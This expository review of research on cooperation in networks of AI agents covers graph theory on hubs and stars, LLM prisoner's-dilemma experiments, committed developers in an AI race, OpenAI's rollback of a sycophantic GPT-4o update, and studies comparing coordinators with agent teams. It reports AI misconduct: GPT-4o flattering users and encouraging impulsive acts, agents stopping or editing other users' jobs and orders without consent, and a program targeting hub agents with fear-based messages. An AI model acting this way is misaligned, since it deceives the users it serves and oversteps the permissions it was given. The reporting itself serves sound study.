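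Simulations can show that wiring matters, but each covers only one setting. Other research derives conditions that hold for whole classes of networks, using a game in which a cooperator gives up c to give each partner b. The table-booking game is an example, with c = 1 and b = 2.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, asked when a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, has a better chance of taking over a population of N agents than the 1/N it would have by luck alone. At each step of their main model, one randomly chosen agent replaces its behaviour with a neighbour's, with a slight preference for neighbours who earn more. Biologists call this death–birth updating, because one individual dies and its neighbours' offspring compete for the place. The preference is slight because the model assumes weak selection,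 meaning that the game has only a small influence on whom agents copy.

If every agent has k neighbours and the population is large, the condition for cooperation is

b/c > k

Suppose a cooperator and a defector are competing to be copied by an agent between them. Cooperators tend to be near other cooperators, and under weak selection the competing cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector does, which gives it an extra benefit b. It also bears a cost c for each of its k neighbours, so it has the higher payoff if b exceeds ck. On a square grid, where k is 4, the benefit must be more than four times the cost. The table-booking game would not meet this condition even on a ring, where k is 2.

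The result changes with the copying rule. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that if an agent may also keep its own behaviour, in proportion to its payoff, the threshold rises to k + 2. If successful agents instead pass their behaviour to randomly chosen neighbours (birth–death updating), selection never favours cooperation. They also tested b/c > k on scale-free networks, using the average number of links for k, and found that it fit slightly less well than on networks with more evenly distributed links. The average doesn't capture how the hubs are connected, which in some networks determines the outcome.

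### One star and two

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the exact condition for any network under weak selection, death–birth updating and averaged payoffs. The condition depends on how long agents at various distances from each other spend behaving differently.

We can find out whether two agents behave alike by tracing each one's behaviour back to the neighbour it copied, then to the agent that neighbour copied, and so on. Each trail is a random walk through the network. If the two trails meet, both agents got their behaviour from the same source and must match. The average number of steps before the trails meet is called the coalescence time, and it equals the average time for which the two agents behave differently after a single cooperator appears. We write t1, t2 and t3 for the coalescence times of agents at the two ends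 of a random walk of one, two and three steps, where the chance of starting at an agent is proportional to how busy it is.

A cooperator competes to be copied with agents two steps away, because both are neighbours of the agent that is about to revise. It falls behind such a competitor by c × t2, since it pays the cost of cooperating during the time when the competitor does not. But its own neighbours are one step away and the competitor's neighbours are three steps away. If behaviour is more alike at one step than at three, the cooperator receives more help, which puts it ahead by b × (t3 − t1). Cooperation is therefore favoured if b/c is greater than

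(b/c)* = t2/(t3 − t1)

provided that t3 is larger than t1. If it isn't, no benefit is large enough.

On networks where everyone has k neighbours, this agrees with the simpler rule. *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives the three times as N − 1, N − 2 and N + N/k − 3, so the threshold is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). With 100 agents and four neighbours each, the threshold is about 4.3, and it approaches 4 as the population grows.

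In a single star, every step of a walk goes from the hub to a leaf or from a leaf to the hub. A walk of one or three steps therefore has one end on the hub and the other on a leaf. All leaves are in the same position, so every hub–leaf pair has the same coalescence time. This means that t3 = t1, and selection never favours cooperation, however large the benefit.

The same result follows from the game itself. Leaves compete with one another to be copied by the hub, but the hub treats them all the same, so a cooperating leaf's payoff is c lower than a defecting leaf's. The hub has no competitor, because a leaf that revises its behaviour has nobody else to copy. The hub's behaviour therefore spreads to the leaf whether the payoff from that behaviour is high or low.

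Now link the hub of one large star to the hub of another. Solving the equations for stars with very many leaves gives these times:

| | t1 | t2 | t3 | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 3 | 2 | 3 | None |
| Two stars, hubs linked | 6 | 5 | 8 | 5/(8 − 6) = 5/2 |

The difference between t3 and t1 comes entirely from rare walks between the stars. With 100 leaves in each star, about one in 200 one-step walks and three in 200 three-step walks cross the link between the hubs. Agents in different stars behave differently for around 200 steps on average, because their trails also seldom cross that link. The crossings therefore add about 1 to t1 and 3 to t3. With more leaves, crossings become rarer and agents in different stars behave differently for proportionally longer, so the difference stays at 2.

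A hub revising its strategy can now copy the other hub as well as its own leaves. A cooperating hub with mostly cooperating leaves earns nearly b − c per link, while a defecting hub surrounded by defectors earns almost nothing. Cooperation is therefore slightly more likely than defection to spread from one star to the other. Within each star, cooperating leaves still do worse than defecting ones, which helps keep the threshold well above 1.

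The stars do not need to be very large. The exact formula in Allen and colleagues gives a threshold of about 2.6 for stars with 20 leaves each. It matters more that the stars are similar in size. Fotouhi and colleagues found that if one large star has α times as many leaves as the other, the threshold is (8 + α + 1/α)/4, which is 2.5 for equal stars but about 4.5 if one is ten times the size of the other. If the hubs of two equal stars are connected through an intermediary instead of directly, the threshold is 3.

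Additional stars make cooperation easier. With m large stars of equal size, whose hubs form a ring or are all linked to one another, the threshold is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2). It falls from 2.5 for two stars to 2 for three and about 1.8 for four, and it approaches 1.5 as m grows. Cooperation in the table-booking game, where b/c = 2, would need at least four stars.

A single hub can also support cooperation if its leaves deal with one another. Allen and colleagues calculated a threshold of 8 for a large star whose leaves are linked in pairs. They found that strong ties between pairs help in almost any network. Suppose every agent in a large population has 11 partners. If each agent deals equally with all of them, the threshold is 11. If each deals with one partner ten times as often as with each of the others, and that partner reciprocates, the threshold falls to about 3.6. Allen and colleagues also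 computed thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. In 71% of these networks, cooperation could be favoured if the benefit was large enough, but the threshold was always higher than the average number of links per agent.

### From linked stars to firms

In the mathematical model, each hub is an agent that plays the same game as its leaves, each leaf deals with only one hub, and behaviour spreads along the same links on which agents play. The results therefore do not establish that one dominant AI firm would be bad for cooperation or that two connected firms would be good. Two firms with overlapping customers would not form two stars, and a firm that supplies a platform or a shared model may not be a player in the game.

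The copying rule also matters. Under death–birth updating, a leaf copies its hub regardless of its own earnings. In the simulations that favour hubs, a leaf copies its hub only if the hub is richer. Maciejewski and colleagues used the second kind of rule and found that a large star could support cooperation if agents added up their payoffs but not if they averaged them. The result that a single star never favours cooperation therefore does not hold for every copying rule.

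The hub advantage survives a change in how agents count payoffs, as long as they keep to death–birth updating. Allen and colleagues also give a formula for accumulated payoffs. It again yields no threshold for a single star, but for two large linked stars it lowers the threshold from 2.5 towards 1, the point at which cooperation is favoured whenever its benefit exceeds its cost. Linking hubs and accumulating payoffs therefore reinforce each other. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (2025) reports that linked stars still favour cooperation if agents give weight to their own behaviour when they revise it, although the threshold can rise or fall with that weight.

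A "favoured" behaviour may be only slightly more likely to take over than one with no effect on payoffs. Two linked stars with 100 leaves each contain 202 agents, so a behaviour with no effect on payoffs, starting from one random agent, takes over about 0.495% of the time. With b = 3, c = 1 and the selection strength Allen and colleagues used to check their formula by simulation, cooperation is above the threshold and takes over about 0.501% of the time, so a lone cooperator still almost always fails. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns against ranking networks by their thresholds alone, since a threshold gives only part of the information needed to compare how well they support cooperation.

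For firms, the star networks suggest the untested hypothesis that cooperative habits spread better among several busy agents that deal with one another than around a single busy agent. A test would need to measure whom the agents copy and how strongly earnings influence them, as even experiments with people have had to do.

### Stars as amplifiers

A star network can hinder cooperation but help other improvements spread. In *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs*, Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak (2005) studied behaviours whose success does not depend on what others do, such as a faster way of searching for flights. They gave each new behaviour a relative fitness r, where r = 1.1 means it spreads 10% more readily than the old one. In a large population with no network structure, a single agent with this new behaviour converts everyone with probability 1 − 1/r, or about 9%. In a large star, the probability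 is 1 − 1/r², or about 17%. The star makes a 10% advantage work like a 21% one, and it makes disadvantageous behaviours less likely to take over. Lieberman and colleagues call such networks amplifiers of selection. In their simulations, scale-free networks also amplified small advantages.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns more than a cooperator against the same partner, so cooperation is not an improvement of this kind. The amplifier result also uses birth–death updating, under which Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection never favours cooperation. Better search routines might therefore spread quickly through a network of AI agents arranged around a hub, while honest dealing has difficulty taking hold.

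However, EvoLudo's *Evolutionary graph theory* notes that the average time a behaviour needs to take over grows without limit as amplification increases. Lieberman and colleagues gave a formula for superstars, more elaborate networks that were supposed to amplify advantages by any desired amount. *On the fixation probability of superstars* proved the formula wrong as stated, but still conjectured that superstars could make the success of a better behaviour almost certain.

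Amplification occurs only if the hub can learn from its leaves. Lieberman and colleagues considered networks in which behaviour spreads outwards from one agent that never copies the others. A new behaviour can then take over only if it begins with that agent. If it is equally likely to begin with any of the N agents, its chance of taking over is 1/N, however good or bad it is.

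## The view that hubs spread whatever behaviour they hold

On a third view, hubs (well-connected agents) spread whichever norm they happen to hold, whether that is cooperation or defection. Agents in the same network can therefore end up honest or dishonest, depending on which of them are hubs.

Some graph simulations suggest that hubs spread whatever behaviour they hold. Nath and colleagues concluded that cooperation on scale-free networks depends less on the number of hubs than on which of them cooperate. *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (2009) placed a group of intermediate agents between a cooperating hub and a defecting one. The leaves around each hub kept to that hub's behaviour, while the intermediate agents kept switching between cooperation and defection.

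In the simulations that favour hubs, a defecting hub eventually earns less than a cooperator and copies it, but only because agents compare earnings. An agent built on a language model may simply respond to how its partners behave, in which case a defecting hub could keep defecting.

### Five hubs among fifty agents

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) tested this with 50 agents running on LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. Each agent's prompt gave it one of the 16 personalities from the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a personality questionnaire. The agents played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of their neighbours. In each round, two agents scored 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0.

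Before each choice, the prompt listed the agent's past games with that neighbour, the neighbour's personality type and the share of all the agent's neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round. It did not include other agents' earnings, so agents could not identify and copy the highest earners. An agent could cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another.

In games between isolated pairs, agents with "feeling" personalities cooperated 76% of the time and those with "thinking" personalities 22%. Qiu then built a scale-free network, gave the five best-connected agents (the hubs) the same personality, and assigned the other 45 personalities at random. The hubs were either ESFJs, who were prompted to value "harmony and cooperation", or ENTJs, goal-oriented leaders who dislike weakness. Cooperation averaged 67.5% with ESFJ hubs and 28.0% with ENTJ hubs, compared with 43.8% when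 the hubs' personalities were also random.

Qiu repeated the experiment with two other random seeds, which change the network and the placement of personalities, and with larger populations in which the top 10% of agents were again the hubs:

| Cooperation rate | Mixed hubs | Cooperative hubs | Hard-nosed hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, first seed | 43.8% | 67.5% | 28.0% |
| 50 agents, second seed | 56.5% | 70.4% | 36.8% |
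| 50 agents, third seed | 49.2% | 54.8% | 27.5% |
| 100 agents | 46.0% | 66.9% | 31.0% |
| 300 agents | 46.2% | 61.5% | 38.8% |

The effect has the same direction in every row, but its size varies. Compared with mixed hubs, cooperative hubs raised cooperation by 24 percentage points (about half) with the first seed, but by only 6 points (about a ninth) with the third. Qiu's claim that the right hubs can double cooperation, from 28% to 67%, is based on the first seed, which was the most favourable, and compares the two kinds of hub with each other rather than with mixed hubs.

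### How much of this is spread?

Qiu's cooperation rate is the share of links on which both agents cooperate. The 50-agent network has 96 links, and the rule that generates it gives the five best-connected agents about 50 of them, including a few that join two hubs. These hubs therefore play in roughly half the games, so changing their personalities would change the cooperation rate even if no other agent reacted.

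The average payoffs give a rough estimate of how often agents cooperated, because a link yields 6 points in total if both agents cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. With the first seed, agents cooperated about 64% of the time with mixed hubs, 81% with cooperative hubs and 49% with hard-nosed ones.

Suppose the hubs change their behaviour while their neighbours go on cooperating 64% of the time. If the hubs always cooperate, mutual cooperation on their links rises from 44% to 64%. Since these are half of all links, the network's rate rises by 10 points. If the hubs always defect, mutual cooperation on their links falls to zero, and the network's rate falls by 22 points.

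| First seed | Cooperative hubs | Hard-nosed hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Observed change | +24 points | −16 points |
| Most that the hubs' own choices could do | about +10 | about −22 |

So at least about 14 points of the increase came from other agents changing their behaviour. These agents may all have been the hubs' direct partners, because full mutual cooperation on every hub link would add 28 points without any change in how the other 45 agents treated one another. The decrease could have happened without any spread, since one agent can end mutual cooperation on a link by itself. Some spread may have occurred towards the end of that run. In the last round, only 19 of the 96 links were mutually cooperative, whereas the links that touch no hub would have supplied about 25 at the mixed population's final rate. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single round of a single run.

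The partners who did change may have been reacting to a personality label. Qiu also ran paired games in which agents had no personality but could see their opponent's type. They cooperated more with feeling types and less with thinking types. A neighbour of an ESFJ hub could therefore have cooperated because its prompt named that type, whatever the hub had done. In other paired games, deleting the record of past play barely changed cooperation (49.3% against 49.0%), so reciprocity seems to have mattered little. A supplier's agent would rarely know its customer's personality type, but it might react to a published reputation score in much the same way.

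A hub's behaviour could more plausibly spread through the line in the prompt that tells an agent how its neighbours behaved. An agent with two neighbours, one of them a cooperating hub, reads that at least half of its neighbours cooperated, and it may then treat the other neighbour better. When Qiu deleted this line from the prompts of mixed populations, cooperation fell from between 37% and 48% to about 24%. Nobody has combined this test with fixed hubs. An experiment that did so, hid the personality labels and counted the links between ordinary agents separately would show how far a hub's behaviour spreads.

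All the hub results come from one small model, far weaker than those behind today's leading agents. Without a personality in the prompt, its agents cooperated only 7% of the time in paired games. The experiment's personalities are therefore better evidence of how prompts can affect such a model than of the norms agents would bring with them.

### Hubs compared with no hubs

If hubs favour no particular norm, a network with hubs should do about as well as one without them when personalities are mixed. Qiu compared the scale-free network with a regular one, in which every agent had four neighbours, and with two "small-world" networks, made by randomly rewiring 10% or 50% of the links in a lattice.

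| Cooperation rate | Regular | 10% rewired | 50% rewired | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, first seed | 47.8% | 45.6% | 36.7% | 42.0% |
| LLaMA, second seed | 64.6% | 62.7% | 58.1% | 54.5% |
| LLaMA, third seed | 52.1% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 45.5% |
| LLaMA, 300 agents | 55.0% | 49.8% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| Gemma | 14.3% | 14.0% | 13.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 5.7% | 5.1% | 6.3% |

LLaMA agents cooperated more on the regular network than on the scale-free one in every comparison, including versions with the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. This is the reverse of what Santos and Pacheco found for agents that copy richer neighbours. Qiu argues that tight clusters protect cooperators while long-range links expose them to exploitation. But Qiu's own measurements don't fit this explanation, because the regular network had the lowest clustering of the four (0.09, against 0.26 for the scale-free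 network and 0.34 for the lightly rewired one). The ranking also didn't hold for other models. Gemma's agents cooperated most on the scale-free network, and Qwen's hardly cooperated on any network.

Without the line about the neighbourhood, the agents had no information about anyone but their current partner. All four networks ended up between 23% and 25%, so the shape of the network made no visible difference.

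The comparison gives the neutral view some support. With 50 LLaMA agents, replacing the scale-free network with a regular one raised cooperation by 6 to 10 points, while replacing hard-nosed hubs with cooperative ones raised it by 27 to 40. Part of the second increase comes from the hubs' own play, but changing the hubs' behaviour still looks like a more effective way to make a network cooperative than changing its structure.

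### One committed developer in an AI race

A stricter test changes so few agents that their own behaviour hardly affects the average. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, using a model whose nodes are AI developers and whose links join rivals. A hub in this model is a developer that competes with many others.

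Each developer either always takes safety precautions or never does. Precautions cost 1 per round, and developers who skip them work faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main examples. Each pair of rivals splits a market worth 4 per round in proportion to speed, and whoever finishes first wins a prize of 10,000. If a developer skips precautions, customers may find out and reject its product for that round, and a disaster may wipe out all its gains.

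In the early race, the prize is 100 rounds away and dwarfs the market. In the late race it is a million rounds away and hardly matters. The model's formulas give the following average payoffs per round if the chance of disaster is 50% in the early race and 10% in the late one, and the chance of being found out is 50% and 60%:

| Your payoff | Early race, rival safe | Early race, rival unsafe | Late race, rival safe | Late race, rival unsafe |
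|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are safe | 51 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| You are unsafe | 76 | 38 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The early race is a prisoner's dilemma in which safety is the cooperative choice. The late race is also a prisoner's dilemma, but unsafe development is the cooperative choice. In the late race, a developer earns more by being safe whatever its rival does, mainly because it takes the whole market when an unsafe rival is found out, yet two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore treat unsafe development in this case as useful innovation that society should want. Their payoffs count a disaster only as a loss to the developer that caused it, and less of this innovation would be considered useful if they also counted harm to the public.

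The simulations used networks of 1,000 developers with four links each on average. Developers added up their earnings and copied one another by the Fermi rule. Compared with networks whose links were spread evenly, scale-free networks generally produced more safety in the early race and more innovation in the late race, though they sometimes led to unsafe development where safety would have been better. Without intervention, hubs therefore mostly helped whichever choice benefited developers collectively, which is closer to the view that hubs protect cooperation.

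The results changed when Cimpeanu and colleagues introduced committed developers, which stayed safe regardless of their earnings. In the late race, placing one committed developer (0.1% of the population) in the largest hub made everyone safe in most runs. Almost all of this change came from safe behaviour spreading to other developers. Safety also spread where it was the worse outcome for developers, so one committed hub could destroy useful innovation that the network had otherwise supported.

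The payoffs suggest why a hub can spread either behaviour to small neighbours. In the late race, a safe hub developer with 20 unsafe rivals earns about 41, while a small rival with two links earns about 2 and will almost certainly copy the hub. If the hub were unsafe and its rivals safe, it would earn about 18 and a small rival about 3, so small rivals would copy it too.

A hub needs better payoffs to spread its behaviour to another hub. A safe hub among 20 unsafe rivals earns 41, while an unsafe hub in the same position earns 23. The committed developer can also win over other large developers because safety has a higher payoff on each link.

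The early race lacked that help. When the chance of disaster was only 10%, unsafe development had the higher payoff on every link, and converting the best-connected developers one after another reduced it only gradually. At a 50% chance of disaster, converting the largest hubs first made safety rise sharply, then level off as smaller developers followed. Starting with the smaller developers among the top 10% produced no such jump. A hub's influence is therefore large, but it depends on the behaviour's payoff.

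The influence of hubs also depends on how developers count their earnings. When payoffs were averaged across markets, scale-free networks behaved much like networks where developers have equal numbers of connections. A regulator that relied on a few large developers to set an example would be assuming that rivals copy developers with higher total profits, rather than those with higher profits per market.

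### Where committed agents sit

Randomly placed committed agents have much less effect. In *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, Cardillo and Masuda (2019) placed committed cooperators at random in scale-free networks of 1,000 agents and measured cooperation only among the agents that were free to change. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose clearly only once more than a quarter of the population was committed. The games differ too much to compare this result directly with that of the single developer in the AI race, but the agents' positions in the network could plausibly explain part of the difference.

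Hubs can spread a behaviour through passive exposure, even when nobody compares earnings. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents playing a matching game, using decision rules extracted from four language models, including GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Overturning a convention took a median of 3% committed agents when they were placed on the hubs, 16% at random and 35% on the least connected nodes. Hubs had more influence because they took part in more interactions.

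This leverage is as useful to manipulators as it is to regulators. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) let a program choose which of 80 simulated agents to influence, with no limits on its methods. The program targeted the hubs with fear-based messages all ten times. Cooperation rose, but a formula in the simulation guaranteed that exposure to messages would raise it, so the experiment is evidence about which agents such a program targets, not about how agents respond.

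Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that network structure had almost no effect. Agents based on eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters exchanged degrees of belief in factual claims. Network connectivity explained practically none of the variation in the final average belief, which depended mostly on each model's bias and the wording of messages. Making 10% of agents committed moved the average by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and often broke up agreement instead of winning the other agents over. Dhayalkar varied how many agents were committed, not whether they occupied hubs, so this doesn't contradict the result on conventions. It does suggest that some models resist a committed minority that would sway other models.

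### When the hub is a shared model

A shared model can give a vast number of systems the same behaviour without any of this copying. The clearest deployed example involves a chatbot rather than interacting agents. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the GPT-4o update, whose rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm. It began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday 28 April and finished about 24 hours later. According to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update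 after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), free users got the old version back first, and ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time.

The new behaviour reached its full audience in about a day, and removing it took about as long once OpenAI had decided to. OpenAI spent most of the five days noticing the problem and deciding what to do. By contrast, the defecting hub in the earlier two-hub example needed thirty-odd rounds on average to copy its cooperative neighbour. OpenAI didn't need to persuade anyone, because it controlled the model and had kept the old version.

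The same central control had let the fault reach users. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of them was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

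Quick correction therefore depended on somebody noticing the problem. Flattery is easy to see, and users could complain about it in public. If an update made purchasing agents slightly more likely to break agreements with other firms' agents, their own users might notice only better prices. Restoring the old model would also not change what the other firms' agents had recorded in their memories in the meantime about whom to trust. After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch and to offer some updates to volunteers first, which would catch a fault while few people were using the new version.

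## The view that one agent serving everyone does better than many

A coordinator is a single agent that acts for every user of a shared resource. Suppose one assistant books for both Anna and Ben and gives their payoffs equal weight. In the table-booking dilemma, their combined payoff is 6 if it books one table for each, 5 if it holds spare tables for only one of them and 4 if it holds them for both, so it books one table for each. In the congestion game, it sends one early and the other late. No norm has to spread between agents, because one agent makes both choices. A coordinator therefore differs from the well-connected agents in the graph models, whose influence depends on their neighbours copying them.

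### Four shared resources

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared coordinators with teams in 77 scenarios. They used two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) and Qwen3.8-max, though not all five in every scenario. A coordinator received every user's request. In a communicating team, each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. A silent team was the same without the messages. The scenarios came from four environments:

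- Compute budget: 4 to 16 researchers run jobs overnight on a shared allowance of tokens, the units of text by which AI firms bill. The allowance is too small for all the jobs.
- Merge queue: four users each want a bug fixed before a software release closes, but the shared testing machines cannot check every fix in time.
- Clinic: urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent must move a routine patient and rebook them.
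- Group orders: 4, 8 or 16 users share a food order or a trip booking, and one of them has made a particular request.

For the first two environments, the table gives the share of the best possible value; for the clinic, the share of urgent patients handled correctly; and for group orders, the share of runs in which the request was honoured. "Team" means the communicating team.

| | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
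|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts scattered over calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Group orders | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Silent teams did far worse on the compute budget, scoring 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. The team beat the coordinator in 5 of the 25 budget scenarios with Sonnet 5, 7 with Qwen and none with Opus 5. The budget scores depend on how much value the researchers assigned to each job. When they replaced these values with random ones in the same order of priority, the number of scenarios the coordinator won changed by at most two.

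### How a team wastes a budget

In one budget scenario, four researchers share an allowance of 100 million tokens, but their jobs need 288 million in total. All the jobs start automatically and take about 900 minutes. If no agent intervenes, the jobs together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the allowance runs out after about 310 minutes, when a typical job is a third done. Unfinished jobs earn nothing. The allowance would cover all 40 of Nadia's tests for a launch review and five of Viktor's ten experiments, but only if Omar gave up his routine checks and Rosa postponed a build that she says can wait until Friday.

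Somebody therefore has to stop jobs early. The coordinator can compare all four requests at once, whereas Nadia's agent starts out knowing only her request and has to ask the others how much their jobs matter.

In large teams, most agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10%, or one or two agents, in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. But across all runs, Paliskara and colleagues found that larger teams' lower scores were associated with low participation, late starts and especially tokens used on jobs that never finished.

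GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank another user's job without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Leaving other users' jobs alone, though it seems a good norm, can give everyone less when every job starts automatically and the budget cannot cover them all. Group scores alone therefore don't reliably show how considerately agents treat one another.

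Teams at the merge queue did act, but they merged fixes in a poor order. In pairs of fixes that a team merged, the more valuable one went first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with about 50% for a random order. The coordinator merged the more valuable fix first in 97% to 100% of pairs. The queue processed fixes in order of arrival, which may have favoured quick agents over those with important fixes.

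### Facts that nobody acts on

In one clinic scenario, 77-year-old Dennis Ashfold, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, calls to move next week's blood test. More than an hour later, his daughter calls a different agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has put him on the antibiotic metronidazole. According to his record, he needs a test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin. Neither call sounds urgent alone. A single coordinating agent would hear both calls, but when different agents take them, someone has to connect the two.

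Agents' failure to connect the facts explains only some of the missed patients. When Opus 5's team missed an urgent patient whose facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the run in 80% of cases. In 57% of cases, the agent handling the patient already had them when it last acted. That agent often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. With Sonnet 5, an agent had all the facts in only 47% of cases, so missing information mattered more.

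More messages did not reliably help. In the clinic runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5's silent team handled 81% of urgent patients correctly, compared with 70% for its communicating team. The silent agents could still read and write notes on patients' records.

Group orders often went wrong because of timing. In one scenario Darius, who has coeliac disease, has left a note asking for two side dishes so that the others can have full meals, which brings the order to $91.90 against a limit of $92. In at least 94% of completed runs across all the scenarios, the user's request had been sent to the agent that placed the order. But agents received messages only between turns, and in a third to a half of runs the agent placed the order before seeing the request. In those runs it honoured the request 19% to 36% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% when it had seen it.

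### Giving somebody the job

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes communication, in which agents pass messages, from coordination, in which someone directs what they do. Several remedies that Paliskara and colleagues tried added coordination. For the compute budget, they added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, even if the lead could only advise, but teams of sixteen did not.

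A team with a lead still has a centre, so this result does not separate the benefit of centralisation from that of making one agent responsible for priorities. The hardest merge-queue scenario comes closer, because some of its remedies had no lead:

| Share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
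| Team that knows the order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| Same, and the last fix must drop out | 83% | 95% |
| Same, with a lead | 95% | 96% |

A lead without guidance made things worse, but a team with a clear order of priority could outperform the coordinator even without a lead. The last three rows each come from only four or five runs, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

The clinic agents didn't need a lead either. Under the best instructions, every agent had to look for a routine appointment to move before turning away an urgent patient, act on what it heard about other people's patients, and book before ending a call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, while their coordinators reached 84% and 74%.

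The researchers reran the group-order runs that had failed. With no changes, agents honoured the request in 46% of reruns with Opus 5 and 30% with Sonnet 5. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference, since being responsible for the order did little to help a lead that had not seen the request. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rates to 73% and 62%.

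Written house rules did less than this block, raising success in fresh runs from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. One rule for food orders told agents not to remove or swap another person's items without permission from that person's assistant. Agents kept breaking this rule, and more than 90% of the harmful edits to other people's items came before any message from the owner's assistant.

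These remedies show that teams can catch up, but they do not make the comparison with the coordinator fair. The clinic coordinator received none of the extra instructions, and the budget coordinator's request ended "Do your best for everyone", with no advice to rank by value. Better instructions might have improved the coordinators too. The clinic comparison, however, initially favoured the coordinator, because the researchers selected scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle well.

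*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns responsibility without a central agent. An agent that delegates a task must monitor it and step in if it fails, and the agent that accepts the task must report on it. The system beat both centralised and decentralised alternatives by up to 18.7 points on task performance. However, its agents all worked towards one goal, so they did not have to reconcile the interests of rival users.

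### A hub that did not take responsibility

A team with a hub can still leave an important job unassigned. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. The programmers had no links to one another, so each team was a star network.

In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but the agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. With Anthropic's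 Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The programmers concentrated on their own parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole system, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it once they had noticed. The table shows how many more sepsis cases the other arrangements caught than the ordinary team, in percentage points averaged over the five models. The second column shows how much of that gain remains after adjusting statistically for whether any agent tested the system, noticed harm and attempted a fix.

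| | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

The most effective single change was to make one of the eight programmers, an agent at the edge of the star, the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. The safety document, a specification that the manager wrote and shared before dividing up the work, hardly affected testing or repairs and seems to have made the programmers more cautious in general. By contrast, neither having the manager review every part nor telling programmers to refer safety concerns to the manager closed the gap.

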